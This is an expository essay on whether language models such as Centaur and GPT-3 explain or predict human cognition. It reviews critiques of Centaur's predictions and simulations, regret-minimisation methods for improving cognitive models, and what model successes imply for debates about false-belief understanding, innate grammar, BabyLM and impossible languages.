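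Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the data to what an efficient process can generate, but Guerzhoy replies that this still allows a great deal of data unlike anything people produce, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. People can carry out some of these procedures themselves, so parts of human behaviour may be impossible to learn. For example, no model could predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key. But failing to predict those messages is hardly a failure to capture human cognition, so anyone repairing the proof would need to find more interesting behaviour that is also provably hard to learn.

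The journal that published the original proof accepted Guerzhoy's criticism in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and Van Rooij and Guest still relied on the result that year. Guerzhoy also questions the use of unproven conjectures here in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), because evolution, a physical process on Earth, produced creatures with human language. This is a weaker objection to the proof, since evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

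Guerzhoy's main objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but it doesn't show that human-like cognition is feasible to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Actual models already predict people's answers far better than chance in hundreds of experiments. That evidence is also limited, because the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and most psychology experiments are simple.

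The criticism of the original three-step argument doesn't depend on any of this. Both clocks are easy to build, and you still can't tell which mechanism a clock has from the time it shows. If someone proved that human-like cognition is infeasible to learn, we should start with a much lower probability that a model shares the human mechanism. If that probability were one in a million, passing the harder test would raise it to about seven in a million. Without such a proof, how much a match should count still depends on how likely the match was without a shared mechanism.

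## Does a model trained on human choices explain them?

Centaur is a language model trained further on millions of choices people made in psychology experiments, so a match between its answers and people's is weak evidence about how it works. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as a way to "predict and simulate human behaviour" in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Its critics mostly accept that it predicts well, but they doubt that it behaves like a person when it generates choices on its own, or that good predictions amount to an explanation.

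### From experiments to text

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments, mostly about learning and decision-making, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They included only experiments that had public records of every choice and that they could put into words without losing much information. They turned each participant's session into one long text, with the instructions followed by every trial. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden. The text for each trial describes a tree's leaves and branches, the key the participant pressed, and the points they won or missed.

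The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B and left its 70 billion parameters unchanged. Next to each of its large matrices W they added two thin ones, L₁ and L₂, so that a layer with input X now computes

XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the influence of the addition. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. L₁ is then 8,000 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 8,000, which leaves only 128,000 numbers to train. Over the whole model, the additions come to 0.15% of the original parameters, or about 100 million. Training took about five days on one chip and adjusted these new parameters to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the participants' responses. The rest of the text served only as input.

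### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for established cognitive models. These scores correspond to giving every response a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. The 14 cognitive and statistical models in the comparison included prospect theory and several models of learning from reward, and Centaur did better in all but one experiment.

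The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur reads a participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust to someone who learns slowly or presses keys at random. A Rescorla–Wagner rule with one learning rate for everybody can't do that. Part of Centaur's lead may therefore come from picking up individual differences rather than from a better account of how people learn.

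Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. One was a new version of the two-step task that replaced the usual spaceships with magic carpets. In the spaceship version, the participant picks one of two ships. Each ship normally flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and the participant may find treasure there. Suppose the left ship makes a rare trip to the right ship's planet and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats whichever choice just led to treasure will pick the left ship again, while someone who plans using the ships' usual routes will switch to the right one. The table gives the average NLL for the magic carpet experiment and two others.

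| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choices among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The three experiments differ in how new they are. The magic carpet experiment changes only the story. Psych-101 has no reward task with exactly three options, but it has some with two and some with more than three. The cognitive model scored 0.98 on the three-option task, close to the 1.10 for guessing evenly, so beating it is a small achievement. Logical reasoning is the most distant from the training data, but Binz and colleagues had no suitable cognitive model to compare on it.

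The experiments in Psych-201 that were new to Centaur provide better evidence of generalisation. Binz and colleagues found an average improvement of d = 0.28 on these experiments, with a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.48. The benefit of Centaur's training therefore carries over to other experiments, though its size is uncertain.

The researchers' conclusions have become more cautious. The preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), called Centaur "the first foundation model of human cognition". The published version drops "first" and says that the next step should be to translate the model into a unified theory of cognition, so the researchers don't claim that Centaur already is one.

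### Good predictions, poor simulations

The NLL scores all come from predicting one choice at a time, with the participant's real earlier choices in the prompt. In a simulation, the prompt instead contains Centaur's own earlier choices and their outcomes. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three experiments. In the slot-machine task, where GPT-3 had shown no sign of strategic exploration, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, which were equivalent in a test with a margin of 3 points. Centaur also tried the less familiar machine about as deliberately as people did. In the two-step task, some simulated participants planned, some repeated whatever was rewarded, and some mixed the two, as in a human sample.

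Namazova and colleagues got much worse results from their own simulations. In a reversal task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur switched to the better machine only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one to the end. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted to the reversal more convincingly. In the slot-machine task that Binz and colleagues had simulated, they found that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left. They also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data and in which people must work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. A cognitive model built for the task did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

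A model that predicts choices well can still simulate them badly, because much of its predictive accuracy comes from the participant's real earlier choices in the prompt. For example, a participant in the reversal task might pick the left machine for 53 trials, notice that it has stopped paying, and pick the right one for the remaining 47. A model that doesn't use rewards and always gives a 95% probability to a repeat of the last choice would predict the participant's choice correctly on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, with an excellent average NLL of 0.08. It would miss the one switch, but on the next trial the prompt would include the participant's new choice, so the model would be right again.

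When this model plays by itself, no participant's choices correct its mistakes. It switches machines about five times in 100 trials, at random moments, and is no more likely to leave a machine that has stopped paying than one that pays well. This failure barely affects the average NLL, because the task was designed around a single informative moment and most other trials are easy to predict. Small errors can also build up in a simulation, since one odd choice gives the model a history unlike those it learned from.

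The evidence from Namazova and colleagues has its own weaknesses. Their reversal data came from a Rescorla–Wagner model, not people, and the test set for their slot-machine predictions included only six people. In the slot-machine task, Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the game went on. A model can match people's total rewards without matching how their choices change over time. This difference in measures doesn't fully reconcile the two results on exploration, and someone would need to run both analyses on the same simulations. Until then, it would be unwise to use Centaur to pilot an experiment without checking it against some real participants.

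### 256 digits and one millisecond

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. Psych-101 includes an experiment in which people repeat lists of digits, and Centaur predicts their accuracy well. But when they made the lists longer, Centaur showed no human-like limit on memory. Bowers (2025) reported that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, when most people manage about seven. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond in a reaction-time task when asked to.

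The digit result is more damaging because Centaur is meant to predict what participants will do. It did not predict that they would fail to repeat 256 digits, even though this is obvious to anyone who has tried to remember a phone number. Centaur apparently learned how often people make mistakes on lists of the usual length without learning that a limit on memory causes them, so its prediction was wrong for a much longer list.

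The millisecond result is harder to interpret, because Centaur has no reaction time of its own and only produces text about one. Bowers also found that Centaur predicts people's reaction times in that task very badly. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a response accounts for response times across many experiments, with an R² of 0.87 compared with 0.75 for Llama. Both findings could be right, because Binz and colleagues fitted a regression to the actual times. Centaur only had to indicate which responses would be slower, not produce a plausible time.

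### Does Centaur need to know the task?

If Centaur predicts choices mainly from earlier choices, as the repetition model does, it might do well without using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models once Xie and Zhu removed the participant's earlier choices.

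*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports tests of Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. In one version, Liu and Ding removed the instructions. In another, they removed everything except the participant's key presses, and in a third, they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the key presses remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

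The test with the misleading instruction does not support a conclusion that strong. The prompt still contained the choices of real participants, who had never seen that instruction, so it described someone who was told to press J but kept pressing other keys too. A reader who understood the prompt would predict that this person would keep disobeying. Only the first few trials, before the disobedience becomes obvious, can show whether Centaur takes the instruction into account. Removing the original instructions is also a weak test, because anyone can work out most of what they said from twenty trials about trees, gardens and points.

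Liu and Ding report that Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (Live Science, 2026), Ding said the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value. In the same article, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in either study, said results on four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

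### Removing one kind of information at a time

The most thorough test so far is by Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 with much the same method and then took information out of the prompts step by step. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left with

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

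where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing evenly. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing. The table gives the averages for eight models and 27 experiments. The last column, which is only an illustration, shows the NLL that each R would mean for a choice between two options, where guessing scores 0.69, if the full prompt gave 0.45.

| What the prompt contains | R | Illustrative NLL |
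|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Vague words in place of stimuli and feedback | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Earlier choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 | 0.76 |

In the third row, each trial keeps its layout, but phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" replace what the participant saw and won. With this change, the models did no better than guessing. If they had predicted choices only from earlier choices and the layout of the text, their predictions would have been only slightly worse. The small loss without instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's result. Xie and Zhu's result also held up on the two tasks where they had found that earlier choices were enough. Oh and Gobet's set includes both tasks, but those tasks turn out not to be typical.

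This is strong evidence against a pure shortcut account, but missing information alone doesn't explain the negative scores. A model without the information could still get an R of 0 by giving every option equal probability. A score below 0 means that the models were confidently wrong, probably because they had never seen prompts like these in training. So some of the drop reflects the unfamiliar text and not the value of the missing information. Training a new model on transcripts with the vague wording and testing its predictions could separate the two effects. The tests also used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are indirect evidence about Centaur.

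Oh and Gobet then shuffled the order of earlier trials. In an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the trials are independent, so their order shouldn't matter, and the trained models' predictions hardly changed. Shuffling did affect the predictions, as it should, in an experiment on choosing between money now and more money later, where each offer depends on the previous answer. The evidence is limited to one experiment of each kind, but if a model were only continuing sequences, its predictions would probably have changed in the first experiment too.

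### A much smaller model does as well

Oh and Gobet also found that Centaur's 70 billion parameters are mostly unnecessary for familiar experiments. Before training, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average NLL of 0.731 on Psych-101. Training lowered this to 0.528, or to 0.513 with larger added matrices. Centaur scored 0.524 when they tested it the same way. A larger model's extra world knowledge therefore contributes very little to predicting new participants in these experiments.

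Model size matters again on new experiments. On 18 experiments from Psych-201, the average NLL of the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as large as on Psych-101. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones, so a good score on held-out participants is a poor guide to how a model will do on a new experiment.

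Training on human choices may not be necessary for some tasks. Da Pelo and colleagues gave language models without such training information about the structure of the two-step task. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. This makes Centaur's success on the task less distinctive, which matters because Binz and colleagues relied on the task for several of their claims. But the result covers only one task, and the other systems are also language models, so it doesn't show that a very different mechanism can produce the same fit.

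### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that even if Centaur predicted and simulated perfectly, it would still be on a path towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it doesn't propose any mechanisms. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to build a whole mind from explicit parts, such as separate stores for facts and skills. Theories of this kind all rule out certain results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, or memories getting easier to retrieve as time passes. If people did behave like that, Centaur could be trained on the data and would learn the pattern as readily as the real one.

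Binz and colleagues partly answer this criticism. In one experiment, participants tried to predict either a person's moves in economic games or those of an artificial agent with similar statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and only 35% about the agent, so the trained model does not fit all behavior equally well. But Orr and colleagues are criticizing the training method, and the same method could have trained Centaur to predict the agent's moves instead.

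Orr and colleagues also note that many of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur received a written description. Nobody has given people the written version to see whether they behave the same way. When a task requires participants to press a key for some stimuli and hold back for others, reading about the stimuli in a transcript is very different from doing the task.

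Even so, Orr and colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource, as do Bowers and colleagues. Oh and Gobet, whose results are the best defence of this kind of model, agree that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They defend a more modest use, in which the model estimates how much of people's behaviour is predictable and a separate, explicit theory explains that behaviour.

### Finding what a theory misses

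An explicit theory can fail to predict a choice because the person was undecided and could have gone either way, or because the theory has left something out. Only the second kind of failure can help to improve it, and the theory's errors alone don't reveal which kind they are. Scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020, uses an accurate but opaque model to tell them apart:

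1. Fit the explicit theory to people's choices and calculate the NLL of each choice.
2. Calculate the NLL of the same choices under the opaque model.
3. Subtract the second from the first and pick out the choices with the largest differences.
4. Look for something these choices have in common, add it to the theory, and start again.

If the theory gave a choice a probability of 0.2 and Centaur gave it 0.8, the difference in negative log-likelihood is 1.61 − 0.22 = 1.39, and the choice is worth examining. If both gave it 0.5, the difference is zero. The theory predicted that choice poorly too, but Centaur did no better, so there may be no pattern that the theory missed.

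Researchers usually need an enormous data set to train the opaque model. Binz and colleagues used Centaur as that model instead of training a new one, in an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Each participant chose between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each one. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. From the transcripts, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. This rule did better than the three strategies from the original study but worse than Centaur. Its score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures poor fit with a penalty for extra parameters, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

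The researchers looked at the ten choices with the largest differences. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals but with the approval of a better expert. The strict rule can't produce such a choice except by accident, so they replaced it with a weighted average. Each expert's approval now counts for

σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125) + (1 − σ) × 1

where the numbers in brackets are for the best to the worst expert, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, differs from person to person. Suppose the best expert approves only of product A, and the two worst approve only of B. For someone with a σ of 0.8, A scores 1 and B scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so they tend to choose A. With a σ of 0.2, B scores about 1.7 and wins easily. The new model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

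This is a good result, and it doesn't depend on Centaur working as people do, because Binz and colleagues only used Centaur to find where to look. The formula is short enough for a psychologist to understand, criticise and test. It isn't entirely new, since other researchers had already proposed ways of blending these strategies. Binz and colleagues also used the same participants to find the pattern and to score the final model, so a new sample would be a fairer test.

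Centaur's weaknesses also limit the method. If its advantage on some task came from people's habit of repeating key presses, the largest differences would reflect that habit and not how people judge products. Centaur can also underestimate how predictable people's choices are. On the card-sorting test, the cognitive model predicted better than Centaur, so Centaur was of little use for improving it. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such models as estimates of the noise ceiling only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. The product experiment meets that condition, because Psych-101 includes other participants from it. But psychologists probably need the most help with kinds of experiment that the models were not trained on.

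### Programs that write cognitive models

In this procedure, a researcher still has to find the pattern in the flagged choices by hand. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, also gave that job to a language model. They sent Qwen3-32B the code of the current theory, together with every choice where it did worse than Centaur by at least 0.05, and asked for an improved version. Across thirty runs on the same product experiment, the average AIC after five rounds was 80.7, still somewhat worse than Centaur's. The best program reached 71.73 and used a similar blend of strategies, but the average is a better guide to what a researcher should expect from a single run.

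GeCCo, a system by Rmus and colleagues, produces cognitive models without needing a model like Centaur. A language model reads a description of an experiment and writes candidate cognitive models as short programs. GeCCo then fits these programs to people's choices and compares them. According to Oh and Gobet, the resulting programs fitted as well as or better than both Centaur and the best models psychologists had written by hand. If so, researchers can often match Centaur's accuracy with a program they can read.

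A readable program isn't necessarily a sensible theory. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and on each task only three of the five final programs were valid. Some of the others used the participant's response to predict that same response, which makes a program fit very well. Some made mistakes such as choice probabilities that didn't add up to one. These errors are objective, though Kwon and colleagues were comparing GeCCo with their own system, DisCo, and 15 runs are too few for a precise failure rate.

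DisCo rejects a program if altering the current choice or later trials changes its prediction, and it removes redundant parameters. When Kwon and colleagues switched off both safeguards in one version of a planning task, the average fit appeared to improve from 221 to 158, on a scale where lower is better. They attribute such improvements partly to programs that violated these restrictions, which anyone selecting models by fit alone would have preferred.

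With the safeguards on, DisCo produced an account of a task in which the best of three options changes every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's model has a single learning rate and explains the differences by how quickly people forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. It predicts that after a change, the longer people have gone without choosing the new best option, the slower they will be to pick it. In the standard model, an option's value stays the same until the person chooses it again, so the length of the wait shouldn't matter. An experiment that varied the wait could test the two accounts against each other.

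## Can a model's success refute a claim about what learning requires?

A language model that explains nothing about how people choose can still count against a theory of how people learn. Some theories hold that nobody can acquire a certain ability without a particular ingredient, such as innate grammar, a body or a social life. Such theories are open to what Ong calls an existence proof, which, unlike the argument from matching answers to a shared mechanism, is deductively valid:

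1. If the ingredient is necessary, nothing acquires the ability without it.
2. This system acquired the ability without it.
3. Therefore, the ingredient is not necessary.

A system doesn't have to resemble a person to refute a claim about what learning requires. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) compares what language models reveal about human language to what aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly. Aeroplanes are a poor guide to birds, but they do refute the claim that flight requires flapping wings.

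### When is the argument sound?

The difficulty is in showing that premise 2 is true and that it contradicts what the theory actually claims. This takes three conditions:

- The system really has the ability. If it passed the test with a shortcut, it is not a counterexample.
- It really lacks the ingredient. Nobody writes rules of grammar into a language model, but its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and post-training adds human feedback to what it learned from text.
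- It had no help that people lack. Most theories of learning are about what a child can learn from a child's experience, so a system with far more experience doesn't contradict them.

In a 2022 chapter, *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman explain that if a model has an advantage over children, such as more text, its success may depend on that advantage. A handicap, such as never having seen anything, makes its success more convincing. A fair test therefore doesn't require a model that resembles a child in every respect. Warstadt and Bowman recommend depriving a learner of the ingredient thought to be necessary, along with any unfair advantages, and checking whether the learner still succeeds.

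### GPT-3 and false beliefs

Psychologists disagree about how people come to understand that others can hold false beliefs. Some think the ability is largely innate, while others think children acquire it partly from language, for example by hearing verbs like "know" and "believe". In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to estimate how much of this ability a learner could get from language alone.

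The experiment used 12 new stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. Each story had 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The first character sees the move in half of the passages and is away in the other half. The versions also varied which location was mentioned first and whether the last sentence was about a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the…") or an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the…"). GPT-3 counted as correct if it gave a higher probability to the location that matched what the first character knew.

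The researchers recruited 1,156 people online, each of whom completed one passage, and kept the 613 who passed attention checks and met other criteria. These people were right 82.7% of the time and GPT-3 was right 74.5%. GPT-3's probabilities shifted significantly in the right direction when the character had seen the move (p < 0.001).

Trott and colleagues then used GPT-3 as a baseline. For each passage, they calculated its log-odds for the original location against the new one. If GPT-3 gave "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, for instance, the log-odds would be ln 3, or about 1.1. They fitted a regression that predicted people's answers from these log-odds, the type of last sentence and the order of the locations. Adding whether the character saw the move improved the fit considerably (χ² = 30.4, p < 0.001), so GPT-3 had not captured everything that influenced people. They concluded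 that language exposure may explain part of the human ability, but that other mechanisms are also responsible.

Trott and colleagues found that a model trained on text shows some sensitivity to beliefs. This is an existence proof, but a modest one, because the version of GPT-3 they used had also been trained to follow instructions, so it had learned from something besides ordinary text. When the models completed the sentences freely, this version was right 73.4% of the time and the original base model 60.4%. In a later essay, *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott warns that training on human feedback may give models an unfair advantage as a baseline for what language alone can teach. Trott and colleagues had excluded models trained that way, but instruction training raises a similar concern.

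The negative result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The regression shows that GPT-3's probabilities don't account for people's answers, but GPT-3 is only one model trained on text, and a better one might account for more. The gap in accuracy between people and GPT-3 also depends on the exclusions, which removed almost half the sample. If the researchers had kept people who failed the attention checks, and dropped only answers that named neither location, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions were still reasonable, since the researchers chose the criteria in advance and three quarters of the wrong answers to the attention checks named neither location.

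### The same stories on 41 newer models

OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 models with publicly available parameters and compared the models' answers with the original human answers. After correction for multiple tests, 14 models were significantly sensitive to what the character knew. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%. For every model, predictions of people's answers based on the model's output still improved when they also included whether the character saw the move.

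Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But size alone may not be enough to reach the human score. The researchers separately tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, which scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. None did better than the best model in the main sample, which had 13 billion. The 41 models also came from only five families, so they are much less varied than 41 unrelated models would be.

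A second finding better illustrates what this method can establish. People were more likely to choose the original location when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it described an action. Most of the models showed the same tendency, and the size of the human effect was near the middle of the models' range. One explanation is that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, and a learner could learn this pattern from text. For this effect, unlike the main one, language statistics are enough in principle to produce a result as large as the human one.

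If a newer model reached 83% on these stories, its success would count against the claim that no system could pass such tests without innate knowledge of minds or a social life. It would also remove one reason for thinking that people need something besides language, since that conclusion depended on the models falling short. GPT-4 has already had a similar success, solving 75% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, which used different stories and much stricter scoring.

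But it would not show that language is enough for a child. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, and newer models have processed far more. Developers of closed models also rarely disclose their training data, which is why Trott and colleagues left these models out. Trott also points out that showing something is sufficient does not show that it is necessary, so even if a model succeeded with only as much language as a child hears, people might still acquire the ability in another way.

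### The dispute over innate grammar

Noam Chomsky and other linguists in the generative tradition have long argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from examples alone. They must therefore be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. This is the poverty of the stimulus argument. The classic illustration is how English speakers turn a statement into a question:

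- The accordion that is being repaired is wet.
- Is the accordion that is being repaired wet?

A child who had heard only simple sentences, such as "The accordion is wet", might conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The accordion that is being repaired is wet" into "Is the accordion that being repaired is wet?", a mistake that children rarely make. The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the structure of the sentence. On the nativist view, children don't need examples to choose between the two rules, because they never consider the one based on word order.

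In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) reports that ChatGPT correctly formed a nearly identical question. Piantadosi argues that language models learn nearly all the important grammatical phenomena without any of the innate principles that generative linguists considered necessary, and that the models "essentially lay this issue to rest". Some linguists had claimed that learning grammar without such principles was provably impossible, and one textbook presents a proof that parts of syntax must be innate. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) finds that evidence against the poverty of the stimulus partly supports Piantadosi's critique.

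Kodner and colleagues reply that language models are not blank slates. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained several kinds of network on a small data set that fitted both a rule based on structure and a rule based on order. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, generalised by structure, although nobody had deliberately given them that preference. Some other types generalised by order. Kodner and colleagues also cite theorems showing that no method can learn every possible language from a realistic amount of data. Any system that learns from little data must therefore favour some languages over others, and they suggest that this bias is a form of universal grammar, the innate knowledge that Chomsky proposed.

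Piantadosi writes that any model has some biases, so this reply doesn't work against him, though it does against anyone who thinks that networks have none. The disagreement is about whether the necessary biases are specific to language. Transformers also work well on images and protein sequences, so their biases are presumably quite general. If "universal grammar" covers any bias that helps a learner, hardly anyone denies that children have it. The theorems don't settle the matter, because they show that no method can learn everything, but not which restrictions a learner of human languages needs.

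### Why trillions of words weaken the argument

The amount of text that models are trained on is a more serious problem for Piantadosi's argument. According to Kodner and colleagues, children hear at most about ten million words a year, and they use most of the major constructions of their language by the age of three or four. At ten million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear as much language as Llama 3.1 was trained on.

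The extra text can change what kind of learning a task requires. If sentences like the one about the accordion, which reveal the correct rule, occurred once in every ten million words, a three-year-old would have heard about three of them and may not have noticed any. Llama 3.1 would have read more than a million. The model could learn the rule from direct evidence, but the child would have to generalise from sentences that fit both rules, which is the problem that the poverty of the stimulus argument is about.

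Some of Piantadosi's other critics pointed to rules that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 despite all this text. English speakers accept "the book that Ann bought and Bill read" but not "the book that Ann bought and Bill read a magazine", and ChatGPT chose the wrong version of a similar sentence. Current models may well get such sentences right, but that wouldn't answer the critics, who accept that a learner could in principle acquire the rule from enough data.

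Piantadosi concedes that current models are trained on at least a few thousand times as much language as children get, and says this is probably their most important limitation as models of how children learn. But he cites evidence that models learn most syntax from the first 10 to 100 million words and use the rest mainly to learn other things, such as facts about the world. He also predicts that small changes to their design will allow models to learn from little data.

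The dispute is easier to follow when you separate three claims that a nativist might make.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No system can learn grammar from examples without innate grammar | Success with any amount of text |
| No system can do so from the language a child hears | Success with a child's amount of language and no other unfair advantage |
| Children do in fact rely on innate grammar | Evidence about children |

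The success of large language models is strong evidence against the claim that no amount of text is enough to learn from. It doesn't test the claim that the amount of language a child receives is too little. No model's success could refute the claim about how children actually learn, though it could remove the main argument for that claim.

### Models trained on child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, addresses the claim about learning from the amount of language a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, in which researchers train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a ten-year-old has heard. The organisers reported that the winning models in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words.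 This suggests that a learner can do well on tests of grammar with far less text than commercial models use.

Such success doesn't yet refute the claim. Kodner and colleagues note that children express many of the constructions in these tests after hearing about a third of 100 million words. The smaller track has far fewer words than a child hears, but the rules let models go through their text up to ten times, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains. Children can't replay everything they hear, although they may rehearse some of it in memory. Much of the text is also written language or scripted speech rather than talk addressed to children.

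The tests may be too easy to pass by a shortcut. In the most common type, as in Hu and Frank's less demanding grammar test, a model only has to give the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability. Kodner and colleagues argue that such tests often don't control for other differences between the sentences that a model could exploit. For instance, if the grammatical sentence also contains more common word pairs, a model that had only learned which words tend to appear next to each other would choose it.

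Recent rounds have tested more than grammar. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 evaluation also measures whether a model's predictions correlate with people's reading times and whether it learns words in a similar order to children. These measures help us judge whether a model resembles a human learner, but they aren't necessary for an existence proof. A system that learns grammar in a very different order from children still shows that grammar can be learned without the ingredient the system lacks.

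The organisers have also let models learn from images or from interaction with another model. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), in the previous round no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones, and no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines. For 2026 the organisers merged these options into the main tracks, partly because few people had entered. Researchers will therefore need to check how a winning model learned. If a larger model wrote some of its training text or corrected its output, the small model may have benefited indirectly from far more language than any child hears.

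### Impossible languages

Another objection is that language models learn too much. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that these systems learn languages that are impossible for people as easily as possible ones. If so, the models could not explain why human languages have the form they do, including why no known language has a grammatical rule that requires speakers to count words.

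In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim that language models learn everything equally well. They rewrote the BabyLM text in unnatural ways and trained a separate small model with GPT-2's design on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence. In another they moved verb endings four words to the right, so that "She walks to the old shop" would become "She walk to the old shop S". The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and the more thoroughly shuffled versions were among the hardest. These results are evidence against Chomsky's claim.

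The linguist Tim Hunter replied that the comparison missed what makes counting rules unnatural. In the ordinary version, the ending comes straight after the verb, so a model could prefer that version simply because the two are close together. A better control would also move the ending away from the verb but place it according to the sentence's structure, for instance at the end of the phrase that the verb begins. A preference for the natural rule would be evidence of sensitivity to structure only with such a control.

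Later studies used more languages, with mixed results. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model mostly learned a real language better than its altered versions, but didn't cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. The same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues found that in most of their comparisons the model learned the real and altered versions about equally well. These results suggest that the models have only a weak and unreliable preference for human-like languages. It is also uncertain whether some of the "impossible" languages are really impossible for people to learn, because researchers can't test this by raising a child on one.

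A system that learned English and every impossible language from as many words of text as a child hears would still refute the claim that learning English from that much text requires innate grammar. But it would be a bad theory of people, because it wouldn't explain why they don't speak the impossible languages.

### What a failure shows

A model's failure is weaker evidence about what learning requires than its success. To show that an ingredient is necessary, you would have to show that every possible system without it fails, and an experiment tests only a few. A model may fail because it lacks the ingredient, but also because it is too small, its training method is poor, it lacks something else that children have, or the test requires abilities unrelated to the one being studied.

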